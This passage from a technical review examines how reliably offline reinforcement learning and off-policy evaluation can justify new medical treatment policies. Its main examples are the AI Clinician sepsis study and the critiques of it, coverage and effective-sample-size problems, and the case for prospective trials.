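A pessimistic learner returns the policy with the highest penalised value, even if current practice has a higher value. In the example, the highest penalised value is 0.742, while the doctors' survival rate is about 0.82. A final safety test would reject the new policy. The learner still recommends drug B because its objective only ranks policies and has no condition for keeping current practice.

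The theorem of Jin, Yang and Wang doesn't fill this gap. It compares the learned policy with the best policy, but the same proof works if current practice replaces the best policy. For the three drugs, it then guarantees that the chosen policy is at most 0.15 worse than the doctors, so survival probably won't fall below 0.67. A hospital would be unlikely to accept a new rule on that guarantee.

Readers can easily mistake a pessimistic method's results for evidence of benefit, as a clinical example shows. In *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (NeurIPS 2025), Yan, Shen and colleagues introduced a method called OGSRL and trained it on 18,923 intensive-care stays of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, the policy chooses a volume of intravenous fluid and a dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise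 blood pressure.

OGSRL has two safeguards. The first is a "guardian" that estimates whether a combination of patient state and treatment resembles those in the records, and the learner may choose only policies that rarely produce combinations that don't. The second is a set of constraints that discourage low blood oxygen and low urine output. Adding the guardian raised the share of the policy's treatments that matched the clinicians' from almost none to 55 per cent.

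The paper reports an estimated mortality of 1.38 per cent under the new policy, against 6.32 per cent under standard care, a reduction of 78 per cent. No patient received treatment on the policy's advice. Yan and colleagues started from the recorded states of real patients, let the policy choose treatments, and used a *nearest-neighbour model* to predict what would happen next from similar cases in the database. They repeated this process to create artificial patient histories, which they then scored.

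They also used a nearest-neighbour model as the simulator for training the policy, so the evaluation shares the weaknesses of the training. If patients on a certain dose did better because they were less ill in some unrecorded way, both models would overestimate the dose's benefit. The policy would learn to use that dose and then score well for doing so. The reported spread of 0.48 percentage points doesn't include this kind of error, because it covers only differences between five training runs.

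The same table also gives reason for doubt, because adding the guardian to CQL raised its estimated mortality from 4.86 to 5.53 per cent, even though the guardian kept it closer to the evidence. The guardian may have prevented some good treatments, or the simulator may overestimate the benefit of treatments for which it has little data.

OGSRL does come with theorems, which state that a policy within the constraints stays near the data and has a predictable value. Part of the error bound is proportional to

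√[ln(1/δ) / (N × h^(2n+m))]

where N is the number of recorded steps, h is the width of the neighbourhood that counts as similar, n is the number of patient measurements and m the number of treatment variables. Here n is 13 and m is 2, so the exponent is 28. If every variable runs from 0 to 1 and h is 0.5, which is a very loose idea of similarity, reducing this one term to 0.1 at δ = 0.05 would take about 80 billion recorded steps. The experiments also replaced the guardian in the theorems with a faster approximation. The 78 per cent figure is best read as a prediction by one model of these patients, and it has no useful error bound.

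### Comparison with a final safety test

The table applies each method to the three-drug example with δ = 0.05. The last column gives the largest fall in survival that each method's theory allows, with probability 1 − δ. The final test takes SPIBB's policy as its candidate and computes the bound with Student's t. For simplicity, the same 1,000 records are used for learning and testing.

| Method | Share given drugs A, B, C | Estimated survival | Largest loss allowed |
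|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB, threshold 100 | 0, 0.95, 0.05 | 0.846 | 1.30 |
| Soft-SPIBB, budget 0.1 | 0.52, 0.25, 0.23 | 0.845 | 0.10 |
| Decision points, threshold 100 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.840 | 0.19 |
| Lower-confidence-bound learning | 0, 1, 0 | 0.840 | 0.15 |
| Final safety test | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.818 | 0 (approximate) |

The final test rejects the candidate because its lower bound is only 0.766. If the estimate stayed the same, the test would need about 8,200 patients to accept the candidate, or 27,600 with Hoeffding's exact inequality. SPIBB's theorem would require 900,000 for the same assurance. So for a problem with one decision, the methods that build in safety act sooner only because they accept a possible loss or rely on a threshold that the theory doesn't support.

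SPIBB's advantage over importance sampling grows with the number of decisions. Laroche and colleagues point out that the amount of data importance sampling needs can grow exponentially with that number, while SPIBB's possible loss grows only in proportion to 1/(1−γ). This advantage depends on the state containing everything relevant to how the illness will progress, which importance sampling doesn't require.

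A hospital could use both approaches, learning a cautious policy from some of its records and testing it on the rest. Deferring to doctors makes the test much easier to pass, because wherever the doctor still decides, the candidate and the behaviour policy are identical. The importance ratio there is exactly 1, even if nobody knows the doctors' probabilities. In the earlier example with ten dosing decisions, the largest weight would fall from 59,049 to 3 if the candidate left nine of the decisions to the doctors.

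## The case for requiring a prospective trial

Many clinical researchers think old records can suggest a better policy but can't justify its routine use. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, compare a study of an AI tool in real use to a Phase 3 trial, the large trial that normally comes before a drug's approval. They accept off-policy evaluation as a way to generate hypotheses, but it can't replace a prospective study, which also shows whether doctors follow the tool's advice and how the tool fits into their work.

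### The AI Clinician

Much of this debate concerns the AI Clinician, a system that recommends treatment for sepsis. Doctors usually give these patients fluids and vasopressors, but they disagree about how much to give and when. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, learned a policy for both treatments from the records of 17,083 admissions to a Boston teaching hospital. They proceeded as follows:

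1. Summarise each patient's condition every four hours, for up to 72 hours, using 48 variables.
2. Sort the summaries into 750 groups of similar cases, and treat each group as a state.
3. Divide the dose of each treatment into five levels, which gives 25 possible actions.
4. Estimate a Markov decision process, leaving out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, and find its best policy. Survival earns a reward of 100 and death −100.
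5. Repeat this with 500 different groupings. Keep the policy with the highest 95 per cent lower bound on held-out patients, using weighted importance sampling and the bootstrap.

The researchers then evaluated the chosen policy on 79,073 admissions to other American hospitals. Its median estimated value was 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors. It recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and vasopressors 30 per cent of the time instead of 17 per cent. Mortality was also lowest among patients who received doses close to the recommended ones.

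These values imply that the new policy would prevent at least half of all deaths. With the study's discount factor of 0.99 and about 14 decisions per patient, the doctors' 56.9 corresponds to a mortality of roughly 18 per cent, close to the recorded 16.4 per cent. The new policy's 84.5 corresponds to roughly 2 per cent, or 8 per cent if discounting is ignored. Such a large benefit from better dosing of two common treatments would be extraordinary, so the size of the estimate is a reason to doubt it. The comparison also depended on how the researchers estimated the doctors' policy. When they varied that estimate 500 times, the new policy's lower bound exceeded the doctors' upper bound in only 66.4 per cent of cases.

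The paper said that the policy needed prospective evaluation in clinical trials, but the publicity was less careful. *AI Clinician can aid doctors in treating sepsis patients*, a trade-press article, reported that the system's decisions matched or beat the doctors' decisions 98 per cent of the time. Nobody could have observed this, because every patient received the treatment that the doctors chose. In the university's announcement, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, Wighton wrote that the system had learned from about 100,000 patients. That is roughly the total in both datasets, but the policy learned from only 13,666 admissions.

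### The critics and the reply

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) challenged the result in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Their most damaging point was that, in the original paper's results, a policy of giving no drugs to anyone scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 models.

A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose 600 of 1,000 patients are mildly ill, half of them get no drugs, and 95 per cent survive with or without drugs. The other 400 are severely ill, all of them get drugs, and 60 per cent survive. Overall survival is 81 per cent. The only patients whose treatment matches the no-drug policy are 300 mildly ill ones, so weighted importance sampling gives that policy a survival rate of 95 per cent. (Ordinary importance sampling would give it 57 per cent, because it still divides by all 1,000 patients.)

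In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that they agreed the no-drug score reflects only the healthiest patients, but argued that their own policy can't have benefited in the same way because it uses more vasopressor than the doctors did. The higher vasopressor use shows that their policy differs from a no-drug policy, but not that the patients whose treatment happened to match its recommendations were as ill as everyone else.

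Jeter and colleagues also objected that the evaluation nearly ignores patients whose doctors disagreed with the policy. Deaths among the sickest patients could therefore barely count against a policy that recommended something their doctors hadn't done. The evaluation was set up so that the policy took its recommended action 99 per cent of the time and one of the other 24 actions 1 per cent of the time. If those 24 were equally likely, a single disagreement would cut a patient's weight by a factor of about 2,400. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that such patients provide little information, but pointed out that this is true whether the doctor or the policy was right. They added that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5 per cent of patients had received the recommended treatment. In the other 237 states, the evidence for the recommendation therefore comes from at most one patient in 20.

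The reply is stronger on the choice of reward. Jeter and colleagues wanted to reward the policy for keeping blood pressure up, because otherwise it might not learn to use vasopressors for that purpose. Komorowski and colleagues cited trials in which improving blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels failed to improve survival or reduced it. They preferred to reward survival to 90 days, which is what matters to patients.

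The two sides also disagreed about the second set of hospitals. In the Boston data, mortality nearly doubled among patients who got much less fluid than the policy recommended, but in the other hospitals a shortfall of up to 1.2 litres made no apparent difference. Komorowski and colleagues attributed this partly to noise in the smaller Boston sample. They also acknowledged that the comparison was flawed because it averaged each patient's deviations over time, so someone who got a litre more than recommended and later a litre less counted as having followed the policy exactly.

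Jeter and colleagues tried to reproduce the work and described a patient whose blood pressure stayed dangerously low for hours while their version of the policy recommended no treatment. This is weak evidence about the original policy, because they trained their own model on 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments, and used one-hour steps instead of four-hour ones.

There was little disagreement about deployment itself. Komorowski and colleagues called the AI Clinician a proof of concept that was "nowhere near ready" to direct treatment and repeated that it needed prospective testing.

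### Three questions for a retrospective study

Three of the AI Clinician's creators also helped write the field's best-known guidelines, *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), which list three questions for readers of such studies. Much of the supporting evidence is in a longer paper, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018), which applies standard methods to sepsis records from the same Boston database.

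One question in the guidelines is whether the system has every variable that influenced the doctors' decisions. If severely ill patients get fluids earlier and die more often, a system without data on severity may treat early fluids as harmful. Even a recorded variable can be lost when researchers compress the records into states. In the 2018 experiments, the researchers sorted patients into 100 groups and learned a policy, then repeated the process from different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26 per cent of treatment choices. With 200 groups, agreement fell to 14 per cent.

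The guidelines also address how much of the data the evaluation uses. The usual measure is the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted patients who would carry about as much information as the weighted data. The 2018 paper used a more generous measure, counting every patient with a weight above zero. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients qualified. Their stays were also unusually short, averaging 3.7 four-hour steps instead of 13. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients. The guidelines conclude that these methods are most reliable for refining current practice, not for discovering new treatments.

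The last question is whether the policy will behave as intended in use. A policy rewarded only for blood pressure may give too much vasopressor, and a policy that suits a hospital today may no longer suit it in a year. Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm selected an option that had no bad results in the data.

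The 2018 paper also undermines the other evidence for the AI Clinician, that patients did best when their doses matched its recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the difference between actual and recommended doses for a learned policy, a random policy and a no-treatment policy. All three plots had the same U shape, with the lowest mortality where the doses matched. Most of the recommended doses were close to zero on the scale of the plots, so the difference mainly measured how much treatment a patient had received, and sicker patients receive more.

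The researchers still considered it unethical to ignore old records that could improve care, and recommended using them to find small changes worth exploring further.

### Requirements from evidence and by analogy

Those who call for prospective testing rely partly on evidence and partly on general argument. Li and colleagues separate the two in their review of devices that pump blood for a failing heart. Some researchers in this field build *digital twins*, models of individual patients that update as new measurements arrive, and use them to train policies for adjusting or withdrawing the device's support.

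Four of the review's claims come from evidence about the devices themselves:

- Randomised trials have tested whether to start support, but not how to adjust it or when to stop.
- The studies that build digital twins or learn policies include only patients already on a device, so they can't show who should get one.
- The learned policies aim to improve measures such as blood pressure, not survival.
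- Nobody has reported running one of these policies prospectively, even without showing its advice to doctors.

Li and colleagues take their other requirements from statistics and from research on other uses of reinforcement learning. A policy should make no recommendation where the records contain no similar cases, and researchers should report the effective sample size. To study who should get a device, they should follow everyone who was eligible, as a trial would. A policy should also run silently before it influences care. Li and colleagues think all these requirements are right, but they note that nobody has tested them in this field and that readers may accept the four claims while disputing these requirements.

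Some of the imported requirements are more open to dispute than others. One study of 379 patients estimated its policy's value in a simulator fitted to the same patients' records. In any field, testing a policy in such a simulator can't reveal the simulator's own errors. The order of prospective tests depends more on judgement about risk, and a policy for sending reminders may not need the same sequence as one for adjusting a heart pump.

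### The stages of prospective testing

In *silent running*, the policy receives live data and researchers record its recommendations, but doctors don't see them. This can reveal that a laboratory result arrives too late to use, or that the policy recommends drastic changes more often than expected. It can't show whether the recommendations help, because patients still get their usual treatment. In the running example, survival would stay at 82 per cent however good the candidate policy was. Silent running also can't test the policy in the situations that its own earlier decisions would have created.

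The next stage is *clinician review*, in which doctors see the recommendations and decide what to do. They may spot dangerous advice, and researchers can record how often they override the system and how long this takes. But a doctor's approval doesn't prove that a recommendation is good, and Zhao warns that people may defer too readily to a machine or start ignoring its alerts. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to advice based on the AI Clinician, notes that recommendations have an effect only if someone acts on them. The evaluation should therefore cover the doctor and the system together. In the running example, if doctors accepted only half of the candidate's changes, chosen at random, 40 per cent of patients would get the high dose instead of 60 per cent, and survival would be 84 per cent instead of 86 per cent.

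A *small supervised pilot* lets the policy influence the care of a few patients under close watch. It can reveal common harms and practical failures, but not a modest change in survival. Among 100 patients, about 14 would die on average under the candidate policy and about 18 under current practice, a difference that chance could easily hide or reverse. A pilot can also miss rare harms. If the policy causes a serious reaction in one patient in 100, a pilot of 100 patients has a 37 per cent chance of including no such case.

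A *randomised trial* can measure the effect on survival, because chance decides who gets the new policy. The hospital would need about 2,600 patients to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in survival from 82 to 86 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If doctors accepted only half the policy's changes, it would need about 11,000. A *stepped-wedge* trial randomises the order in which sites adopt the policy, rather than randomising patients. For low-risk decisions, such as when to send a message encouraging exercise, a *micro-randomised* trial can randomise the same person many times.

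Even a successful trial shows only an average benefit in the places and period it covered. A policy may fail in a hospital with different staffing or record-keeping, and adopting it changes the data the hospital later collects. Zhao therefore recommends continuing to monitor the policy, and reviewing it, withdrawing it or running another prospective test if its performance drops or the patients change.

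### Objections to requiring a trial

Trials are slow, and there are too many candidates to test them all. Testing all 500 of the AI Clinician's candidate policies separately, with 2,600 patients each, would take 1.3 million patients. If the new policy is better, waiting for a trial leads to avoidable deaths, as does rejecting the policy after a safety test. But the hospital doesn't know in advance that the policy is better, and adopting it immediately could cause as many deaths if the estimate were wrong.

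Current practice is often untested too. Komorowski and colleagues stress that decades of research haven't settled how much fluid a sepsis patient needs or when to start vasopressors. Li and colleagues report that protocols for withdrawing heart support rest on single-hospital studies and expert proposals, not randomised trials. One heart-support device that has been tested in a trial, a balloon pump for patients in shock after a heart attack, did not reduce mortality. It is therefore inconsistent to treat current practice as proven while demanding a trial of every alternative. But doubt about current practice doesn't make an untried policy any better, and it makes a trial easier to justify, because neither group of patients is knowingly given worse care.

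A trial's conclusion is only probable, as are the lower bounds that Thomas and colleagues use. Murray and colleagues cite pooled trials of vasopressin and similar drugs in septic shock, in which the risk of death was 0.95 times that of the comparison group (95 per cent confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04). This result is compatible with anything from a 13 per cent reduction in the risk of death to a 4 per cent increase.

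The important difference is that a confidence interval from a randomised trial covers most of the error, while one from hospital records leaves out the error from wrong weights or missing variables. In a trial, researchers set the probability of each treatment, so doctors' unrecorded reasons can't influence who gets which policy, and most of the remaining error is due to chance, which the interval measures. The same reasoning favours Thomas's approach where a company has already randomised its decisions and logged the probabilities, because those records are close to a trial.

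### Using old data to choose what to trial

A middle position is to use off-policy evaluation to choose candidate policies and a trial to decide whether to adopt one. Starting a trial can reasonably require weaker evidence than changing everyone's care, because a trial exposes fewer patients and can be stopped early. A hospital might require 95 per cent confidence before adopting a policy directly, but 80 per cent before starting a cautious pilot.

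Alves, Laurentino and colleagues (2026) develop a version of this idea in *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments*. They start from old A/B tests, in which a company randomly assigned customers to different options in fixed proportions. As results arrive, an *adaptive experiment* instead shifts assignments towards whatever seems to work for each kind of customer. It is more complicated to run, so the company first needs to know whether it is likely to be worth the extra effort.

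The method uses one part of the old data to fit models of how customers respond, and the rest to compare several adaptive policies with fixed ones by doubly robust estimation. In one simulated problem, an option succeeded with 80 per cent of one group of customers, 50 per cent of a second and 10 per cent of a third, while the alternative had the opposite pattern. The adaptive policies scored higher in the evaluation, which used 3,000 old records. When run in the simulator, they succeeded about 70 per cent of the time, against 47 per cent for giving everyone the same option. When customers didn't differ, adapting offered no advantage over always using the better option.

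Alves and colleagues also applied the method to three real datasets. In a marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, the confidence intervals for the best adaptive and fixed policies overlapped substantially, so they saw no good case for an adaptive experiment. In an advertising dataset with 2.5 million records, the adaptive policies had clearly higher estimated values, and they judged these policies worth deploying. Results were inconclusive for the third dataset, which covered 614 people from job-training research, because the groups overlapped too little.

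Nobody ran the recommended experiments, so the results on real data don't show whether the advice was right. The simulated follow-up used the same response rates as the old data, which Alves and colleagues describe as a best case. The method also evaluates a fixed version of each policy, although adaptive policies keep changing as they learn, so the researchers trust it to separate adaptive policies from fixed ones but not to rank similar adaptive policies.

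Hospital records would be a harder test of the method, which covers only single decisions and works best when the old assignments were random. The job-training data are the most like hospital records because they had selection bias as well as poor overlap, and the results on them were inconclusive. A trial can expose the mistake if biased records lead a hospital to test a poor policy, but the hospital may never discover that it rejected a good one, because no trial takes place.

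## Whether the records cover the alternative

The three views disagree first about how often real records contain enough examples of the actions a candidate policy would take. Thomas and colleagues rely on the safety test to reject a candidate when relevant data are scarce, and Laroche and colleagues change the policy only where data are plentiful. Many clinical researchers think the gaps are usually so large that little useful could be learned with either precaution. Each view fits some records. An advertiser can log millions of randomised decisions, while a hospital may have only a few dozen patients whose treatment matches a learned policy.

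### When a recorded probability is zero

A candidate has *overlap* with the behaviour policy if, for every state s that the candidate can lead to and every action a,

π(a|s) > 0 implies πb(a|s) > 0

Suppose the doctors in the running example had never given the high dose. Its importance weight would be 0.6/0, which is undefined, but the calculation wouldn't fail, because no recorded patient would have that weight. Every patient would have received the low dose and have a weight of 0.4/1 = 0.4. Ordinary importance sampling would give an estimate of 0.32, as before, and weighted importance sampling would give 0.80, the survival rate on the low dose. The candidate's true value could be anywhere from 0.32, if the high dose killed everyone, to 0.92, if it saved everyone. More records of the same kind wouldn't narrow this range. The only visible sign of the problem would be an average weight of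 0.4, when it should be close to 1.

*A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies* (2026) turns the definition into a yes-or-no check. For each patient state, the records must contain at least one case in which a clinician took the action the strategy prescribes, whether that is discharging the patient from intensive care or keeping them there.

An analyst can always get an estimate by fitting a model and extrapolating to treatments that nobody received, or by dropping the patients for whom the policy has no support. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) tested both options in simulations. With extrapolation, the confidence intervals contained the true effect less often when more of the policy's treatments fell outside the well-covered region. After dropping patients, the intervals contained the effect for the remaining patients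 91 to 97 per cent of the time. But they missed the effect for the whole population more often as the sample grew, because the extra data narrowed them around the effect for the remaining patients. The paper's own method instead gives a range of possible effects, like the 0.32 to 0.92 above.

### Effective sample size

More often, the records do contain the candidate's actions, but only rarely. The formula for the effective sample size shows how much information is left after weighting:

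ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²

The effective sample size is n if all n patients have equal weights, and 1 if one patient has all the weight. In the running example, the average weight is 1 and the average squared weight is 0.2 × 3² + 0.8 × 0.5² = 2, so 1,000 patients give an effective sample size of about 500.

Suppose the choices are independent in the version of the example with ten decisions per patient. The average of a product of independent numbers is the product of their averages, so the average squared weight doubles with every decision.

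| Decisions per patient | Largest weight | Average squared weight | Approximate ESS of 10,000 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 5,000 |
| 5 | 243 | 32 | 313 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 1,024 | 10 |

With ten decisions, 10,000 trajectories provide roughly as much information as ten trajectories would with full weight on each. A survival rate near 0.86 estimated from ten patients has a standard error of about 0.11, nearly three times the 0.04 advantage the hospital hoped to detect in the one-decision example.

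The formula can also overstate the effective sample size on real data. Under the candidate policy, about 17 per cent of patients would get the high dose at least eight times out of ten. Under the doctors' policy this is so rare that 46 per cent of datasets with 10,000 trajectories would contain no such patient. In those datasets the largest weights would be missing, so the formula would typically give an effective sample size close to 100 instead of 10.

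Published figures vary widely. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* reports an effective sample size of 0.21 per cent of the patients in the stroke registry described earlier. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) found an extreme lack of overlap in a cohort followed for ten years. Keeping only people with more than a 1 per cent chance of receiving either treatment helped at one year, but most of the problem remained at five. In one restricted group, the effective sample size was about 25 to 35 per cent of the original number. Most of the remaining difficulty came from who had started treatment in the first place.

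The same decline occurs outside medicine. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) studies a policy in which a language model writes N answers to a question and a scoring function picks the best. On a set of mathematics problems, the effective sample size was 3,973 prompts when the model wrote a single answer. With 256 answers per question it was only about 25, and with 512 it dropped to roughly 10.

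### Weighting decisions instead of histories

Part of the problem comes from weighting each history as a whole. *Marginalised importance sampling* instead weights each recorded state and action by its occupancy ratio, which van der Laan and Kallus also estimate. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018) proposed such a method in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*.

Their example has states arranged in a circle. The behaviour policy usually moves clockwise, and the candidate policy moves anticlockwise just as often. After many moves, the weights for whole histories vary enormously. But the two policies are mirror images, so in the long run they spend the same share of time in every state. The correct weight for a decision is therefore the ratio of the two action probabilities, however long the process has been running.

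In general, the two policies visit states at different rates, and the analyst has to estimate the ratio w(s) between them. Liu, Tang and colleagues use the fact that, in the long run, the flow into each state must equal the flow out. If w is correct, the average of w(s) × π(a|s) / πb(a|s) over all recorded moves that end in state s′ is w(s′), where s is the state each move started from. Most states in a large problem appear only once, so the analyst can't check this state by state. The method instead averages the imbalance over many states, using many different weightings, and chooses the w that makes the largest average imbalance as small as possible.

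This still requires the doctors' probabilities. Nachum, Chow and colleagues (2019), in *DualDICE*, removed that requirement. In the earlier example of an occupancy ratio, a state and action made up 2 per cent of the records and 6 per cent of the candidate's decisions, so the weight was 3. This is also the number x that minimises ½ × 0.02x² − 0.06x. Nobody knows the 6 per cent, so Nachum and colleagues replace x with the difference between a new function ν at one decision and its discounted expected value at the next:

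x(s, a) = ν(s, a) − γ × E[ν(s′, a′)]

The sum of these differences along the candidate's path is just ν at the first decision, because everything else cancels. The hospital can compute that term from patients' starting states and the candidate's probabilities, without running the candidate.

These methods avoid the product of ratios by assuming that the state contains everything relevant about the past. If each day's dose in the ten-decision example affects only that day's reward, and the patient's state doesn't depend on earlier doses, the weights stay at 3 and 0.5 and the average squared weight stays at 2. But if survival depends on the total number of high doses, the state has to include the running total. A patient who ends with eight high doses then has a weight of 1,640, the same as in ordinary importance sampling, so the methods offer no improvement. They help only to the extent that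 different histories lead to the same state.

The methods also need a family of functions that can represent the weights and, except for the method of van der Laan and Kallus, a second family rich enough to detect wrong weights. They still need coverage. Nachum and colleagues assume that every state-action pair the candidate would produce appears in the data distribution, and that the ratio of its frequency under the candidate to its frequency in the data is no larger than some constant C.

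### What modelling can't replace

Even a good model cannot always make up for poor coverage by pooling information from similar patients. Several theorems each describe a family of problems on which every algorithm needs a very large dataset, even under assumptions that seem favorable.

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, assume that the Q-function of every policy is exactly linear in d known features, and that the records vary all the features as evenly as possible. These conditions would be ideal for ordinary regression, but evaluating a policy over H decisions can still take on the order of (d/2)^H records, or about a million for eight features and ten decisions.

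At each step, their construction includes one state that never appears in the records and whose features blend those of the recorded states. The linear formula predicts this state's value correctly in principle, but adds up small errors from all the recorded states. With eight features, this doubles the error, and the doubled error becomes part of the target for the previous decision. Over ten decisions, the error grows about a thousandfold. So the records can cover every feature well and still not cover the situations that the candidate leads to.

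A better choice of data doesn't always help. Zanette (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, gives the learner the best set of states and actions that anyone could choose in advance, along with the exact rewards and transition probabilities for each. With d features, some problems still require a number of observations that grows like (1/(1−γ))^d, which is about 10 billion for γ = 0.9 and ten features. Each observation reveals only the difference between the current features and γ times the next ones. In some directions the two can cancel, and then even exact observations contain no information. The missing information is in a tiny region that a fixed dataset will probably miss, but an online learner can find it by using each result to choose the next observation.

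Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, assume much stronger coverage, in which the records include every state and action that any policy could reach, at least one-sixteenth as often as they occur under that policy. The learner also knows that the true Q-function is one of two possibilities. In a medical version of their construction, Drug 1 has a known success rate of 3/8, while Drug 2 leads to one of a huge number of intermediate conditions, from which the success rate is either 1/4 or 1/2. The records also include conditions that neither drug causes, but don't label them as such.

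In the first case, drug 2 causes half of the recorded conditions and a quarter of those end in success, so these successes make up 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 of the records. In the second, it causes a quarter of the conditions and half of those end in success, which also gives 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. The other outcomes are equally frequent in both cases. The records consist of separate steps, so an analyst may see that drug 2 led to condition 4,017 and that someone with condition 82 recovered, but will rarely see both facts about the same condition. Foster and colleagues call this *over-coverage*, because the irrelevant records cause the confusion.

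Any algorithm provably needs at least a constant times S^(1/3) records, where S is the number of states. S^(1/3) is only 100 for a million states, but it is 10^16 for the 10^48 states that 48 measurements at ten levels each can produce. The result therefore matters mainly when the number of states is practically unlimited. A weaker version holds when real policies generated the data.

Keeping whole trajectories can help, because each one shows the drug, the condition and the outcome for the same patient. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* (Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári, 2024) proves that if every policy's Q-function is linear and the records cover every policy, about C⁴H⁷d⁴/ε² full trajectories are enough to find a policy within ε of the best. The amount of data needed no longer depends on the number of states. But with C = 5, H = 10 decisions, d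 = 8 features and ε = 0.1, the formula gives more than 10^15 trajectories even without its constants, and nobody knows whether a fast algorithm exists. The paper also cites a 2024 result by Jia and colleagues that if only the candidate's own Q-function is linear, evaluating the candidate can still take exponentially many trajectories.

Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) show in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* that good data along the best policy's path, which is all pessimism is supposed to need, isn't enough in general, even with Bellman completeness. The learner can narrow the true Q-function down to a few possibilities and still be unable to tell which policy is safe, because each possibility is compatible with several environments.

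In the table, Δ is the gap in value between the best action and the next best, and constants are omitted.

| Result | What the records cover | Records needed | What can make the problem feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Every feature | (d/2)^H | Data close to the candidate's own situations, or completeness |
| Zanette | The best set chosen in advance | (1/(1−γ))^d | For some of these problems, choosing data as results arrive |
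| Foster and colleagues | Everything any policy can reach | S^(1/3) | Completeness, stricter coverage, or a suitable family of weights |
| Liu, Snyder and Wei | The best policy's path | (1/ε) × min(√S, 1/Δ²) | A large Δ, or a penalty for leaving a reference policy |

These are worst cases, and a hospital's problem may be much easier. But the theorems show that a good model fit and a large dataset aren't enough to defend an estimate. The analyst also needs a reason to believe that one of the conditions in the last column holds. Staying close to current practice is the easiest condition to arrange, because the hospital chooses the candidate policy.

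### What to do about poor coverage

A hospital can measure the support for a candidate and let it influence which candidate it chooses. Chapagain (2026), in *CASP*, a paper from April 2026, does this for recommender systems that first choose a method for producing a shortlist and then choose an item from it. A new shortlisting method can offer items that the old system never showed, so overlap can fail before the second choice even begins. CASP gives each policy in a fixed library the score

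score = (doubly robust estimate of value) − λ × B

where B, the *support burden*, is the average squared importance weight. In the running example, B is 2 with one decision and 1,024 with ten. The user can also set a maximum burden and choose the policy with the highest estimated value below it.

Chapagain tested CASP on a public dataset of film ratings. Choosing by estimated value alone gave a policy with an estimate of 0.888 and a burden of about 658 million. CASP chose one with an estimate of 0.831 and a burden of 39.6. The first policy put roughly 65 per cent of its probability on choices that the logging system could never have made. The software replaced the logging system's zero probabilities for those choices with one in a billion, so the burden of 658 million isn't a meaningful ratio.

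In this test, the effective sample size was higher for the unsupported policy (352) than for CASP's (213), wrongly suggesting that the records covered the unsupported policy better. This can happen because the formula uses only the weights of actions that someone took. In the running example, if the doctors never gave the high dose, every patient has the same weight of 0.4. The effective sample size for 1,000 patients is then 1,000, the maximum, although the records contain nothing about 60 per cent of the candidate's decisions. CASP's burden also counts the actions that the candidate would take and nobody did.

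A major limitation of the test is that the film dataset doesn't record which films the system offered or with what probability, so Chapagain had to invent the logging system. In simulations with known true values, the policies CASP chose were slightly worse on average than those chosen by estimated value alone (0.7147 against 0.7176), but had a somewhat lower burden (26.8 against 31.3). This suggests that CASP picks policies whose estimates are easier to trust, but not that it picks better policies. The penalty also doesn't shrink as records accumulate, so a user with ten times the data would have to lower λ by hand.

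Restricting the candidate directly can greatly increase the effective sample size. If the candidate in the ten-decision example gave the high dose with probability 0.3 instead of 0.6, the weights at each decision would be 1.5 and 0.875, and the effective sample size of 10,000 trajectories would rise from about 10 to about 5,450. The hospital would give up most of the possible benefit, but it could measure what was left. SPIBB's count threshold restricts the candidate state by state. The main best-of-N results are restricted to N ≤ 256. With N = 512, the measured harm remaining after a safe-selection rule roughly doubled for the doubly robust estimator (from 0.12 to 0.24 in one test), although it stayed near zero for plain importance weighting.

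Abstaining makes sense when even a restricted candidate lacks support. Steier recommends that a hospital with poor coverage report a range for the candidate's value and wait for more data before deploying. The hospital can also abstain only on the uncovered decisions and leave those to doctors, or use the variant of van der Laan and Kallus's method that stops counting rewards at the first uncovered action. That variant also estimates the share of the candidate's discounted activity that comes before that point, which directly measures coverage. If the share is 30 per cent, the value estimate leaves out the other 70 per cent.

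Only new data can fill the gap. In the ten-decision example, 100 patients treated under the candidate would provide about ten times as much information about its value as the 10,000 old records. This is a strong argument for a small trial, though those patients would bear the risk that the records couldn't rule out. Randomising only the uncertain decisions would expose them to less of the new policy. The hospital would learn about those decisions, but it wouldn't directly test the whole policy.

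### What a decision-maker should see

A single estimate with a confidence interval hides most of these problems. Before trusting one, the person responsible for deployment should ask for:

- **The unsupported share.** This is the proportion of the candidate's decisions that have no recorded counterpart, or only a handful, with a description of the patients concerned. A total of 5 per cent could include every patient with kidney failure.
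- **The weights.** The average should be near 1. The largest weight, and the share of the total held by the ten most heavily weighted patients, show whether a few charts determine the result.
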